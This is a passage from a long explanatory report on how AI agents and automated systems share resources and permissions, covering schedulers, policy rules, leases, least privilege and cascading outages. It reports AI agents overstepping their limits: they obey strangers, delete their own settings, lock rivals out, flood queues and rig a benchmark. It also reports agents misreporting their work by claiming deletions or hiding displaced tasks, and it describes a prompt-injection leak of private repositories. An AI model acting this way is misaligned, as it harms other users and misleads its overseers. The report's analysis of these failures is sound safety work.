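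ZEBRA's estimates also cost money. At half budget, they cost about a third as much as the budget, and the main comparison does not count this. When Hamri and Talgam-Cohen charged this cost to the budget, ZEBRA still won on the programming tasks at 80 percent of the unlimited spend, but its advantage on a set of question-answering tasks at half budget was no longer statistically significant. Most of the tests used GPT-4o models, which are now old, but the methods ranked the same when newer models managed the budget.

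An earlier study, *Self-Resource Allocation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues, 2025), tested whether language models could assign one task to each agent at the lowest total cost when the costs were already known. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method, always finds the best assignment, in time that grows with the cube of the number of tasks. Larger models found the best assignment more often than smaller ones, but some answers were invalid, for example because they gave one agent two tasks, so there is little reason to use a language model when the costs are known.

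They also tested how closely a model should direct others, in a game where up to six agents cook meals to order. These are the results with six agents.

| Arrangement | Orders completed | Cost | Orders per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet chooses every action | 98 | $27.10 | 3.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet plans, Llama 70B agents choose actions | 77 | $15.90 | 4.8 |
| Llama 70B agents work without a plan | 40 | $26.00 | 1.5 |

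The planner replanned only when an order arrived, was finished or expired, which limited calls to the more expensive model. Planners also did better when given each agent's success rate, which they estimated poorly on their own. Current models are much stronger and have different prices, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

### Scheduling the agents' commands

The agents that want a resource can also supply the estimates. *ToolSched* (Zou, Gu and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that share one computer. With each command, an agent estimates the memory, processor time and disk access it will need, and a fixed program queues the command until there is room. The program treats memory as a strict limit, because a command can fail if memory runs out. It lets processor and disk demand go slightly over capacity, since that only slows commands down. Waiting does not harm the agents,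 because a delayed command looks the same to them as a slow one.

The agents' memory estimates were off by an average of 420 megabytes on a machine with only 4 gigabytes. ToolSched corrects them by comparing the estimates for the last 256 commands with what those commands actually used. If commands have typically used a tenth of what agents asked for, it treats a request for 500 megabytes as a request for 50. This reduced the average error to 43 megabytes.

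| Method | Tasks completed | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| Run everything at once | 64 of 75 | 3,392 s |
| Reserve each task's highest need throughout | 75 of 75 | 6,837 s |
| ToolSched | 75 of 75 | 3,254 s |

Reserving the highest need for every command is a fixed quota. It was safe but slow, because most commands need far less than the peak. ToolSched was as reliable and took less than half the time. The paper does not report repeated runs, so small differences in time mean little, but the difference between the last two methods is large.

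ToolSched leaves open whether a language model could improve the program's rules while it runs. Zakerian tested this in a simulation of self-driving cars that send tasks to nearby servers. Some tasks, such as detecting obstacles, are urgent, and others, such as updating a map, can wait. A fixed program assigned every task, taking urgent ones first and then those with the nearest deadlines. In one version, language-model agents could adjust the program's settings once every 40 tasks.

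Under a steady load, the model made no difference, because the program was already close to the best achievable. During a surge of urgent tasks, the model raised the share that met their deadlines from 75.7 to 76.3 percent. The improvement was statistically significant but small, since a perfect schedule would have reached about 83 percent. A simpler learning method with control of similar settings brought no improvement. The language model was small, and a stronger one might gain more. It would still be too slow to wait for, so the program must keep using its old settings until a reply arrives.

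### A model proposes and a program enforces

Designs like these increasingly have a language model judge or propose, while a program decides what can happen. *Evaluating the Efficacy of LLM-Based Reasoning for Multiobjective HPC Job Scheduling* (2025) describes a simple version for supercomputers. A model suggests the next action, and a simulator checks it against limits such as available memory. The simulator carries out the action if it is feasible and otherwise rejects it with an explanation, which the model takes into account in its next attempt.

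Amazon Web Services (AWS) recommends a related design in *AGENTREL04-BP01 Implement the arbiter agent pattern for coordinated multi-agent systems*. Agents handle routine work themselves, and an arbiter agent steps in only when there is a conflict. The arbiter's rules are stored separately, so people can change them without replacing it, and conflicts it can't resolve go to a person. AWS warns that sending every interaction through the arbiter would create a bottleneck. The guidance reports no tests, so it isn't evidence of how well the design works.

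On the 100-watt probe, a model could read the scientists' notes and conclude that the drill matters more than the camera. A planner would then look for a schedule that fits both, and a switch would stop any instrument from starting if it would take the total above 100 watts. If the model misjudged the notes, the probe might fail to drill its hole, but it would not trip its power supply.

The program can prevent only the mistakes it checks for, and the switch checks only the total power. Similarly, ToolSched doesn't consider how important a command is. When memory runs out, it stops the command that has exceeded its estimate by the most for the time it has been running, even if that command is the most important one on the machine.

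A model arbiter can take importance into account, but it learns about importance from the people and agents who want the resource. Rosa's build was the obvious one to drop because she admitted that Friday was fine. If she had written that Monday's launch depended on it, the coordinator could not easily have checked. An auction can discourage exaggeration because the bidder may have to pay for it, but there is no such penalty for making a message sound more urgent.

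AWS suggests settling conflicting decisions by confidence scores, which have the same problem. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that if a coordinator favours the most confident agents, an agent can gain priority over another by overstating its confidence. The paper proposes auditing the confidence that agents report and scoring them to reward honesty.

Users can also mislead a model about who they are. In *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had simulated users try to get protected information from a shared model, sometimes by falsely claiming authorisation. Claude Sonnet 5's score for protecting the information fell from 99.7 to 91.1 out of 100 over ten rounds. GPT-5.6-Sol scored 99.9 for protection but only 60.4 for helping users who did have access. Conflicts between honest users also caused errors, with GPT-5.6-Sol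 carrying out 94.2 percent of instructions correctly when users agreed and 86.8 percent when they did not. Yang and colleagues recommend checking authorisation outside the model.

A fixed program can still be misled by false reports if it gets its inputs from the components, so the choice of rule matters even when a program applies it. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) tested fixed rules that match agents with partners according to their stated preferences. Some agents misreported their preferences under rules that lying can exploit. Some of them got better matches at others' expense, while others did worse. Agents mostly told the truth under two rules where lying can't help.

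False reports about resource use are easier to correct than false reports about importance. ToolSched can measure how much memory a command used and adjust the next estimate, but it can't measure how much a launch review mattered. To judge importance, the arbiter needs a ranking from someone with authority over all the users, like the release manager's order in the merge queue.

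## When the contested resource is permission to act

The release manager could settle the order of the merge queue because nobody else in the queue claimed that authority. In many systems, though, the components compete for authority itself. They may hold overlapping rights to change files, restart servers or remove users.

Components that have permission to act can undo each other's work. A limit on total use doesn't prevent this, because permissions don't run out. Suppose the probe's radio and camera controllers are both allowed to turn the craft. The radio controller points the antenna at Earth, the camera controller turns the craft towards a crater, and the radio controller turns it back. Neither job gets done, even though the probe stays well under 100 watts.

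Some permissions also control other permissions. A component that can grant and revoke access can end a dispute by revoking its rival's access. AI agents sharing a server have locked one another out of it.

### When two policies disagree

In a large organisation, several people write the rules on who may do what, and two of their rules can give different answers to the same request. XACML 3.0, a standard for writing such rules from the industry body OASIS, therefore has policy writers choose a combining rule in advance. Each policy returns Permit, Deny, NotApplicable if it doesn't cover the request, or Indeterminate if an error gets in the way. Leaving errors aside, the three best-known combining rules work as follows:

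- Deny-overrides: a single Deny settles the matter, however many policies return Permit. If no policy returns Deny, one Permit is enough.
- Permit-overrides: a single Permit settles the matter, however many policies return Deny.
- First-applicable: the program goes through the policies in their listed order, and the first one that covers the request decides.

Suppose an AI agent asks to restart the payment server at 2 a.m. on the last night of the month, while month-end billing is running. The operations team's policy lets the agent restart any server at night, but the finance team's policy forbids restarting the payment server during month-end billing. The last column of the table shows what happens if the program can't evaluate the finance policy because the billing calendar is offline.

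| Combining rule | Both policies work | Finance policy fails |
|---|---|---|
| Deny-overrides | Deny | Indeterminate |
| Permit-overrides | Permit | Permit |
| First-applicable, operations listed first | Permit | Permit |
| First-applicable, finance listed first | Deny | Indeterminate |

Someone has to configure what the enforcing program does when it gets an Indeterminate result, because that result doesn't settle whether to allow the action. For the payment server, the program should refuse.

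Deny-overrides is the safest choice in this case, but it gives every policy writer a veto, and one careless ban can stop work wherever it applies. Permit-overrides lets the loosest policy win, while first-applicable makes the outcome depend on whoever orders the list. The standard's only-one-applicable rule returns an error when two policies cover the same request, leaving people to resolve the overlap.

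Sempf (2026), in *The Arbitration Patterns*, applies these rules to AI agents that answer to different parts of an organisation. He recommends requiring both parts to permit an action unless one has agreed to defer to the other, and stopping if the system can't confirm the information it needs. He equates "both must permit" with deny-overrides, but they differ when one policy doesn't cover the request. If the finance team had forgotten to write a rule about restarts, deny-overrides would let the agent restart on the operations team's Permit alone, while requiring both to permit would block it.

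### Leases and fencing tokens

Two agents may both have permission to deploy software to a server and still need to take turns. A lease suits this better than the plain locks that Cursor's agents failed to release, because a lease expires automatically.

*Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) proposed time-limited leases for computers that keep copies of a server's files. While a computer holds a lease on a file, nobody can change the file without that computer's approval. If the computer crashes or loses its connection, the server waits until the lease expires and then allows the change.

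A short lease frees the resource sooner after a crash but needs renewing more often. In Gray and Cheriton's model, a computer reads a file R times a second under a lease of t seconds, so each request to the server covers 1 + Rt reads. At their measured rate of 0.864 reads a second, a 10-second lease covers 9.6 reads, so the computer sends about a tenth as many requests as it would if it asked before every read. Longer leases reduce the number of requests only slightly further. An AI agent would usually need a longer lease, because a single reply from a language model can take minutes.

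A lease may expire without its holder noticing. *How to do distributed locking* (Kleppmann, 2016) explains this problem and its remedy. Suppose a lock service leases a server to one agent at a time, for ten minutes, and numbers each lease.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:00 | Agent A gets lease 7 and starts preparing version 1.4 |
| 10:05 | Agent A stalls |
| 10:10 | Lease 7 expires |
| 10:11 | Agent B gets lease 8 |
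| 10:14 | Agent B installs version 1.5, which closes a security hole |
| 10:16 | Agent A resumes and sends version 1.4 |

If the server accepts whatever arrives, it replaces version 1.5 with 1.4 and reopens the hole, and both agents report success. To prevent this, each agent sends its lease number with every deployment. The server stores the highest number it has accepted, which is 8, and rejects any deployment with a lower number. Kleppmann calls this number a fencing token.

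Agent A can't solve the problem by checking its lease just before it sends the new version, because it could stall between checking and sending. The message can also arrive late. Kleppmann cites an incident at GitHub in which the network delayed messages by about 90 seconds. The server therefore has to make the check, much as Git makes the final check on a worker's changes. etcd, a data store that programmers use for such locks, comes with two small programs that reproduce the failure and the remedy.

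Google's lock service, Chubby, was using this technique ten years earlier. Burrows (2006) writes in *The Chubby lock service for loosely-coupled distributed systems* that it requires one extra number in each write request and one "if" statement in the file server.

Comparing numbers would not have stopped agent A if it had resumed at 10:12, in the brief period after agent B got its lease and before B sent anything. The highest number on the server would still have been 7 or lower, so the server would have installed version 1.4. Chubby lets the server make a stricter check by looking up whether the lease is still current. Agent B could also send its number to the server before doing anything else. Neither method helps if agent A stalls halfway through copying its files, since B then takes over a server with a mixture of old and new files.

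### Least privilege and the confused deputy

Leases limit when a component may act but not how much it may do in that time. Engineers limit the latter by following the principle of least privilege, giving each component only the permissions its job requires. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) traces this principle to Saltzer and Schroeder in 1975.

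People seldom follow the principle of least privilege. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites one vendor's finding that accounts on its customers' cloud systems used 1 percent of their permissions. It also gives the example of a coding assistant that has to summarise the open issues in one code repository. The assistant needs only two read-only tools, but one common kind of access token gives it about 40, of which 16 can make changes, and lets it use them in every repository its user can access.

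Spare permissions are dangerous even if the component that holds them is well behaved, because somebody else may get it to use them. Hardy describes the classic case in *The Confused Deputy*, from a computer company called Tymshare in the 1970s. Customers could run a compiler and name a file for its debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write to a system directory, because it recorded usage statistics there, and the same directory held the company's billing records. One customer named the billing file as the output file. The operating system confirmed that the compiler had permission to write to that file and let it overwrite the bills.

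*The Confused Deputy* describes a compiler that wrote to a billing file on behalf of a customer who had no right to touch it. The compiler was acting on both its own authority and the customer's, and the access check did not distinguish between them. Neither a lease nor a combining rule would have prevented the write, because no policy forbade the compiler to write to that file.

The incident persuaded Hardy that systems need capabilities. A capability is a reference to a resource that also carries the right to use it, and programs can't forge one. In a system with capabilities, the customer would have had to give the compiler a capability for the file instead of typing its name, and no customer had one for the billing records.

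AI agents can become confused deputies too. Parkinson and colleagues describe a reported case in which a malicious instruction in a public repository led an agent to publish the contents of its user's private repositories. Each permission was reasonable by itself, but the combination was dangerous because the agent had access to private data, read text written by strangers, and could send information out.

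The same combination can arise across a team of agents. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) proposes checking, before deployment, how permissions spread over several agents might combine. For example, one agent might be allowed to read salary records and another to email people outside the company. Neither can leak the salaries alone, but together they can if they exchange messages. Reviewing each agent separately would miss this risk, just as checking the probe's instruments in pairs misses the overload that three of them cause.

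### Agents that obeyed strangers

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week study in February 2026 in which twenty researchers tried to make six AI agents misbehave. Four agents ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each had an owner and could use email, a chat server and an unrestricted command line.

The agents did most of what people other than their owners asked, as long as it didn't look harmful. One gave a stranger a list of 124 emails and then the full text of nine that had nothing to do with that person. A researcher who was not the owner asked an agent to delete a confidential email. The agent had no tool for that, so, after asking the researcher twice for approval, it wiped its own email setup. It reported that the email was deleted, but it was still in the mailbox on the provider's website. The owner had to reinstall the email software.

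One agent removed several members, including researchers, from its chat server because their names were on a list of banned users written by someone with no authority over the server. In another case, the agent mistook a researcher for its owner, deleted its own memory and settings files, and handed over administrative access. Both cases are reasons not to let any component that takes requests from the public revoke access.

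The agents also refused many requests. They would not forge an email's sender or edit stored messages directly, and one turned down more than 14 versions of an attempt to make it spread harmful instructions. But they were inconsistent. When the same researcher asked two agents to move a file, one refused and the other complied. The agent that had refused later warned the other, which promised to be stricter, but Shapira and colleagues found no record of the promise in its memory files.

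They argue that such agents have no "stakeholder model", meaning no reliable way to track whom they serve and what they owe everyone else. The agents tended to satisfy whoever was most insistent or had spoken last. A system prompt can name the owner, but the model receives the owner's instructions and a stranger's message as the same kind of text.

These case studies show that the failures can happen, but not how often. The researchers were trying to cause them, and ignored the agent software's security advice against letting untrusted people talk to the agents. Newer models may also resist better. Even so, several of the failures required a permission that the agent had no reason to hold. An agent without permission to remove members can't act on a false ban list, whatever model it runs on.

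### Tools that lend devices and accounts

Some current tools lease shared resources to agents. nochoco-lee's *Arbiter* is a program that lends Android phones, phone emulators and circuit boards to coding agents. An agent requests a lease, waits in a queue, and receives a token to include with its commands. A wrapper around the usual control program checks the token and passes the command on.

The developer calls the tool an alpha version and publishes no measurements of how well it works. Its token identifies the lease holder but isn't an increasing number that the phone can check, so a command that stalls after passing the wrapper could reach the phone after the lease has passed to another agent. The tool has a feature for handing over the lease while a command is still running, which should make this rare on a single computer. It coordinates cooperating agents but does not isolate them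 from each other.

For accounts, companies already use systems that grant extra access for a limited time, either automatically or after someone approves it. Noyan points out that these systems don't work out which permissions a task needs from its description. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a research system that goes further, AgenTRIM, which hides the tools an agent doesn't need for its current step. Its developers tested it against simulated attacks. The same review finds no agreed way to evaluate such systems, and argues that tests should also count wrongly refused requests, delays and the burden on users. Tests against attackers also provide little evidence about whether several honest agents sharing an account will stop undoing each other's work.

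### Fixed in advance or granted during the task?

Designers of these systems disagree about when to decide what an agent may do. Some want people to set an agent's permissions before work starts, because people can then review them calmly and nothing the agent reads or hears during the task can change them. Others reply that nobody can foresee what a general-purpose agent will need. A coding assistant that summarises issues today may have to repair a failing build tomorrow, which means changing code.

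Noyan measured how much each approach reduces the risk from an agent's permissions, using 600 task descriptions from a fictional company with six departments. Each task was labeled with the permissions it needed, out of 15. He weighted the permissions by risk and compared each method with giving an agent all 15. Fixed limits for each department removed only 27.9 percent of the weighted risk. Adding a small language model that predicted the needed permissions from each task description raised this to 84.4 percent.

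A test on 100 of the tasks showed that the drawback was blocked work. Noyan also tried Claude Haiku 4.5 in place of the small model.

| | Small trained model | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks missing a permission they needed | 21% | 11% |
| Tasks given a permission they didn't need | 23% | 42% |

Before the experiment, Noyan decided that a usable system should block fewer than 10 percent of tasks and reach an average precision of at least 90 percent. Neither model met both criteria at any of the six settings he tried. With only 100 tasks, the 21 percent figure is compatible with a true rate of about 14 to 30 percent. The 84.4 percent figure also overstates performance because it counts the removal of permissions that tasks needed, so a system that granted no permissions would score 100 percent.

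Fixed bans on risky combinations of permissions did worse. Without the model, they removed a further 11.5 to 13.6 percent of the weighted risk in three departments, but blocked 6 to 31 percent of those departments' legitimate tasks. Noyan concludes that a program should enforce such bans while the agent works, when it can detect which permissions the agent actually combines. This supports deciding during the task, at least for combinations of permissions.

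Deciding later requires someone or something to judge each request. A person's approval can become a formality. Parkinson and colleagues cite a vendor's figure that users of its coding agent approved 93 percent of requests. Most of those requests may have been reasonable, so the figure doesn't prove carelessness, but people who nearly always say yes are likely to miss the rare request they should refuse. A language model can be misled, as the owners in *Agents of Chaos* discovered. Noyan's model decides before the agent starts, so the agent can't argue with it, but he accepts that it would grant too much if an attacker had altered the task description.

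Agents also don't reliably limit themselves. In tests that Parkinson and colleagues cite, 6 of 11 agents picked a more powerful tool than they needed in over 30 percent of 544 scenarios. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) reports that training a small model to use less authority reduced the rate at which it exceeded its task's requirements from 4.56 to 0.79 percent. The paper recommends using this training alongside enforced limits, not in place of them.

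Permissions granted during a task can also outlive it. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep their memory between tasks, warns that an agent can still hold a permission long after the user's consent has lapsed, and that this usually goes undetected. Granting permissions as leases would address much of this problem.

Parkinson and colleagues propose a compromise that they call elastic least privilege. An agent starts with a few permissions and can lease more, but only within an outer limit set by its owner. Each lease costs points from a budget that refills over time, and powerful permissions cost more. The cost also rises as the agent approaches a forbidden combination, by a factor of

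1/(1 − φ),

where φ is the fraction of the combination it has already held. Suppose the forbidden combination is private data, strangers' text and a way to send information out. The factor is 1.5 once the agent has held one of the three and 3 once it has held two, and the arbiter always refuses the last one. Giving a permission back doesn't lower φ, because what the agent has read stays in its context.

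The design is still a concept, with testing left to later work. But it narrows the disagreement to how wide the owner's limit should be, because an agent that persuades the arbiter still can't get past that limit. The probe's engineers know all four jobs before launch, so they can keep the limit tight with little loss. For a general coding agent, a tight limit would block useful work every day, so the owner has more reason to widen it and rely on short leases.

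## How failed arbitration makes the whole system unsafe

Some of the worst failures on shared systems started with components that worked as designed and stayed within their permissions, so an owner who gives an agent wide permissions has to worry about more than its mistakes. On Mars Pathfinder, for example, the routine check that kept resetting the computer worked as its programmers intended.

A local conflict can spread in several ways. Components may repeat refused requests until little else gets through. Automatic programs may send commands based on outdated information. AI agents may mistake ordinary contention for an attack and fight back.

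### Refused requests that multiply

In an experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026, AI agents managed job queues for a system with limited bandwidth. When they had no other way to coordinate, they soon set up background programs that sent the system 30 requests a second to take their jobs. In one run, the agents sent 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117.

An agent gains by asking more often, but not if all the others do the same. Suppose ten agents each ask once a second, and a free place goes to whichever agent asks next, so each gets a tenth of the places. If one agent starts asking 30 times a second, it sends 30 of every 39 requests and gets about 77 percent of the places. If the other nine copy it, each agent is back to a tenth, and the system has to handle 300 requests a second instead of 10.

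Anthropic gives figures for only one run and does not say how many jobs the system could have accepted, so it is unclear how much work the flood prevented.

A flood like this should end when the agents stop sending requests. Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues (2021), in *Metastable failures in distributed systems*, described a kind of overload that can outlast its cause. In a metastable failure, a brief event overloads the system, and the system's own reactions keep it overloaded after the event ends.

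Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, use a small model to show how this happens. In each time step, 30 new requests arrive at a server that can answer 35. Users' software repeats any unanswered request every four steps. The following table shows what happens when the server stops for a while and then restarts at full speed, assuming each step lasts one second.

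| | Server stops for 2 seconds | Server stops for 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Requests waiting at the restart | 60 | 540, of which 240 are repeats |
| Requests arriving in the next second | 30 | 90, of which 60 are repeats |
| What follows | The queue is empty after 12 seconds | The queue keeps growing |

After the longer stop, the server can answer only 35 of the 90 requests arriving. The queue gets longer, more requests wait over four seconds, and the users' software sends more repeats. The server takes requests in order of arrival, so every repeat it answers duplicates a request it has already answered. It runs at full speed but does less and less useful work, even though demand has been normal since the restart.

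The tipping point is surprisingly low. The server can spare 5 answers a second, and each overdue request adds one repeat every four seconds, so about 20 overdue requests use up all the spare capacity. With capacity s, normal demand r and an interval of T between repeats, the threshold is

(s − r)T.

One remedy is to lengthen the delay after each failure. If the software waits 4 seconds, then 8, then 16, and so on, it sends four repeats in the first minute instead of 15. In the model, this removes the failure. Farahbakhsh and colleagues prefer to have the server answer new requests before repeats, because nobody then has to wait longer between attempts. This remedy needs no extra capacity. In the example with the 10-second stop, 300 original requests are waiting at the restart. The server answers 35 originals a second while 30 arrive, so it clears the backlog in a minute.

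Admission control also helps, because a server that rejects new work can catch up on its queue, but it has to cover retries too. The scheduler built by Agyemang and colleagues applies the same limit on simultaneous requests to every retry as to new work, and it did well in their simulations.

Anthropic's agents kept asking even though the system refused almost every request. If the system had kept each agent's place in line, asking again would have gained nothing. Anthropic instead suggests a central forum where agents could agree on rules. It reports no test of this for the job queue, and warns that the result would depend on the agents' instructions and the model's tendency to collaborate.

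### Why sound components keep each other overloaded

Neither the server nor the users' software in the model has a bug. Farahbakhsh and colleagues call such faults "sins of composition" and explain them with a measure of how far each component is from a good state. A component's own actions never increase its own measure. For the server, with Q requests waiting, the measure is

max(0, Q − s).

For the users' software, with P requests unanswered, it is

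max(0, P − (s − r)T).

Each component can bring its measure down to zero if the other one behaves well. But the software's repeated requests raise the server's measure, and the server's answers to them don't lower the software's. The paper proves that a metastable failure can happen only in a ring of components, each of which can make things worse for the next. A deadlock also requires a ring, but the kind that allows metastable failure can exist for years without causing trouble. Whether it causes trouble depends on which work the components do first, which arbitration determines.

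The overload can also arise without any retries. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) describes a load test at Twitter on a busy day. A long queue of jobs filled the computers' memory, so the software spent more time clearing out old data, which slowed the jobs and made the queue longer. Engineers cut the load to more than 20 percent below its pre-peak level, but the share of successful requests kept falling and did not return to an acceptable level until they restarted the service.

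The same researchers searched hundreds of public incident reports and found 21 metastable failures. Retries sustained more than half of them. In over 55 percent, engineers had to cut the load directly to end the failure. The outages lasted from 1.5 to 73.5 hours. Because the incidents were all serious enough for a public report, and the researchers sometimes had to guess at the cause, these figures are weak evidence of how often smaller failures of this kind occur.

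Systems are most at risk when operators use them efficiently. In one of the survey's examples, a database can answer 300 requests a second. Engineers add a cache, which stores recent answers and handles 90 percent of requests, so the system can serve 3,000 a second. If the cache fails, the database receives ten times the requests it can handle. Limiting the system to 300 requests a second would be safe but would waste nearly all the benefit of the cache. Mars rover engineers faced the same tradeoff when they decided how much time to leave between activities.

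Retries saved most of the AI coding agents in the replay of the April 2026 incident, so abolishing them would be a mistake. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (2025), by engineers at a large cloud company, reports that the company's resilience mechanisms prevent or limit the vast majority of failures. Retries work well against a short fault but become dangerous when the fault lasts long enough for a backlog to build up.

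### Commands based on old information

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes how two automatic programs at Amazon's cloud division made one of its main databases, DynamoDB, unreachable on 19 October 2025. Customers and many of Amazon's other services rely on DynamoDB. To reach it, a program looks up its name in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's address book. In the Northern Virginia region, the lookup returns a list of load balancers, machines that spread requests across the servers behind them.

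Amazon had split the job of updating this list between two kinds of program. A Planner watches the load balancers and regularly writes a new plan of which ones to use. Three Enactors, in separate groups of data centres, put the plans into effect. They work independently so that the service can carry on if one of them fails. That night, two of them interfered with each other:

1. Enactor A checked that its plan was newer than the one in force, which was true at the time, and began to update a series of addresses.
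2. Unusual delays held it up, and it had to retry several of the updates.
3. The Planner meanwhile produced many newer plans.
4. Enactor B took one of the newest plans and quickly applied it to every address.
5. Enactor B then started a clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied.
6. At about the same moment, Enactor A reached the database's main address and replaced the new plan with its old one.
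7. Enactor B's clean-up deleted that old plan, and every entry for the main address vanished with it.

At 11:48 p.m. Pacific time, programs that looked up the database's address began to get none. The deletion also prevented any Enactor from applying another plan, so engineers had to repair the system by hand. They restored the addresses by 2:25 a.m.

The Enactors already had protection against writing to the same address at the same time. It worked, but it only kept two changes from mixing and could not stop an old change from being applied after a newer one. Remote Agent had stopped on Deep Space 1 because of a similar gap between a check and the step that relied on it.

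The remedy is to check that a plan is still current when applying it, and fencing tokens are an established way to do this. If plan numbers had served as tokens, the address book would have rejected Enactor A's update in step 6. A second check, during the clean-up, could have prevented the deletion of a plan that was in use. The database would then probably have remained reachable through an outdated list.

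AWS switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide and promised to correct the timing fault before using them again. It also promised further protections against applying incorrect plans, but its summary does not describe their design.

### How the outage spread

The database was working again before 3 a.m., but customers had problems until the afternoon. Other automated programs had reacted to the outage in ways that caused new conflicts.

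Amazon's customers rent virtual machines that run on its physical servers. A management program holds a lease on each server and must check in with it every few minutes, which requires the database. During the outage, the leases gradually expired. When the database came back at 2:25 a.m., the program tried to renew leases across the whole region. There were so many that the attempts timed out and went back into the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse", and it fits the description of a metastable failure, because the program stayed overloaded after the original fault was gone.

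Engineers had no procedure for this. At 4:14 a.m. they limited incoming work and began restarting some of the machines that ran the program, which emptied their queues. By 5:28 a.m. every server had a lease.

New virtual machines could now start, but a backlog delayed their network settings, and some went into service before the settings arrived. The programs that check the health of load balancers then got results that alternated between failing and passing, even for healthy machines, so the programs took machines out of service and put them back. This extra work slowed the checks, which triggered an automatic measure that removed more capacity. Engineers turned that measure off at 9:36 a.m.

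Here the checking programs could revoke capacity, as an arbiter can, and they did so based on readings unrelated to the machines' real condition. One of Amazon's promised changes limits how much capacity a single load balancer can remove when health checks fail. Another slows incoming work according to the length of the waiting queue, which is a form of admission control. Both are sensible responses to the failure, but the summary presents them as plans and reports no tests.

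### Agents that treat contention as hostility

Unlike the programs at Amazon, which followed fixed rules, AI agents can form views of one another's motives, and those views may be wrong. Anthropic tested this with three copies of one model, each on its own virtual machine. All three had orders to rewrite the same Python server program, each in a different language. At first, none of them knew about the others. Anthropic ran 120 of these four-hour episodes for each model.

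When an agent in this position finds that its work has disappeared, the likely reason is that someone else has different orders. But the models Anthropic tested all quickly assumed that others were obstructing them on purpose. They shut down one another's programs, locked one another out of the server and disguised what they were doing. Some of these actions ran automatically and repeatedly, so the conflict could continue without further decisions by the agent that started it.

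Each agent's defence also looked like an attack to the others. If one agent protects its version by stopping every rival program, the others see the sabotage they suspected and have more reason to respond in kind. This feedback loop is much like the one between the overloaded server and the users' software, except that here each agent worsens the others' view of its intentions.

Anthropic sorted the endings into four groups:

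- Force: one agent took away the others' access.
- Withdrawal: all the agents but one gave up.
- Truce: all three agreed to stop or found another way to settle the matter.
- No settlement: the conflict was still going on when the time ran out.

Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or without a settlement, while 98 percent of runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. In many of the runs that ended well, the agents left notes apologising to one another, removed their harmful code and asked for a human to step in.

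The 98 percent figure covers only how the runs ended. In some runs with Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview, one agent locked the others out and later reversed the lockout. Anthropic concludes that more capable models do not necessarily coordinate better and can take forceful action sooner. If the server is in use, a lockout can do lasting damage within minutes, even if the agents later reach an agreement.

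A truce can also serve users badly. In several episodes, the Mythos 5 agents held a contest over which version of the program ran fastest. The agent working in the Rust language looked for measures that would seem neutral to the others but favour Rust. It won, and the other two abandoned their users' orders. The agents had settled the conflict peacefully, but nobody had authorised them to decide which user should get their way.

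### How far the cases generalise

The server experiment differs from most real work in ways that make conflict more likely. No timetable could have satisfied all three orders, since the program had to end up in one language, whereas the four jobs on the 100-watt probe all fit if they run at the right times. The experiment also had no arbiter, so it can't show how well one would have worked. But Anthropic based the setting on behaviour it had observed in real use.

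The agents were also copies of one model, and copies tend to react alike. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents played a repeated game in which each could cooperate or betray the other. They all chose the same strategy and betrayed one another at the same time, which lowered everyone's score. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more, because they will have different histories and will not all run on Claude.

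Evidence from everyday use is limited. A social media post in June 2026 described an agent that had cancelled two other agents' jobs to free processors, but a single post can only suggest that this happens outside experiments. In the study where agents shared a token budget for several users, some models cancelled other users' jobs without agreement.

Xie, Li and colleagues (2026) built the broadest test, *ClashBench*. It has 268 cases in which an agent's task needs something that an existing task is already using, such as disk space, a file lock or a meeting room. They confirmed that each conflict was real by checking that the new task worked without the existing one, failed while the existing one was running, and worked again once the existing one had stopped. The agent could inspect and stop the existing task, but it wasn't told who owned that task or whether interfering was allowed.

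In 44.5 percent of runs across 17 models, the agent finished its own task and made the existing task fail. One agent that needed a graphics processor to train a model shut down a program that was using the processor to answer requests. Another cancelled a team's regular meeting to book the room for a client. Each then reported success without mentioning what it had done. In 31.9 percent of the runs where an agent displaced another task this way, the agent mentioned neither the conflict nor its resolution in its final report.

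These conflicts are more ordinary than three incompatible orders, and they involve one agent and a program that can't provoke it, so agents can harm other work without feeling threatened. But every case was designed to contain a conflict, so the 44.5 percent is not an estimate of how often agents do this in normal use. The omissions in the reports also don't prove that the agents meant to hide anything. An agent may leave out a step because it considers the step unimportant, though the effect on the owner of the cancelled meeting would be the same.

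### Are the instructions and the access to blame?

Some people would blame such cases on whoever set the agents up. A manager who gave three engineers incompatible orders and full control of one server would also get a fight. An agent without permission to revoke access can't lock the others out, however hostile it thinks they are.

*Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026) describes a common source of these conflicts. Each agent in a shared system is told which resources it is responsible for, but the system also lets it act on other agents' resources. If it does, another team's software release may miss its deadline. The log records the action as permitted, so investigators may not connect it to the delay.

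Agents displaced fewer existing tasks when Xie and colleagues told them to avoid affecting those tasks, and more when the instructions allowed them to stop local programs. But agents still displaced some tasks even when told to avoid affecting them.

Better instructions are also hard to write when nobody sees all of them. Each order to rewrite the server program was reasonable by itself, but the orders conflicted with each other. Writing for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson argues more generally in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026) that a group of agents may lack safety properties that every member has, such as a willingness to accept correction, so tests of single agents can miss the danger.

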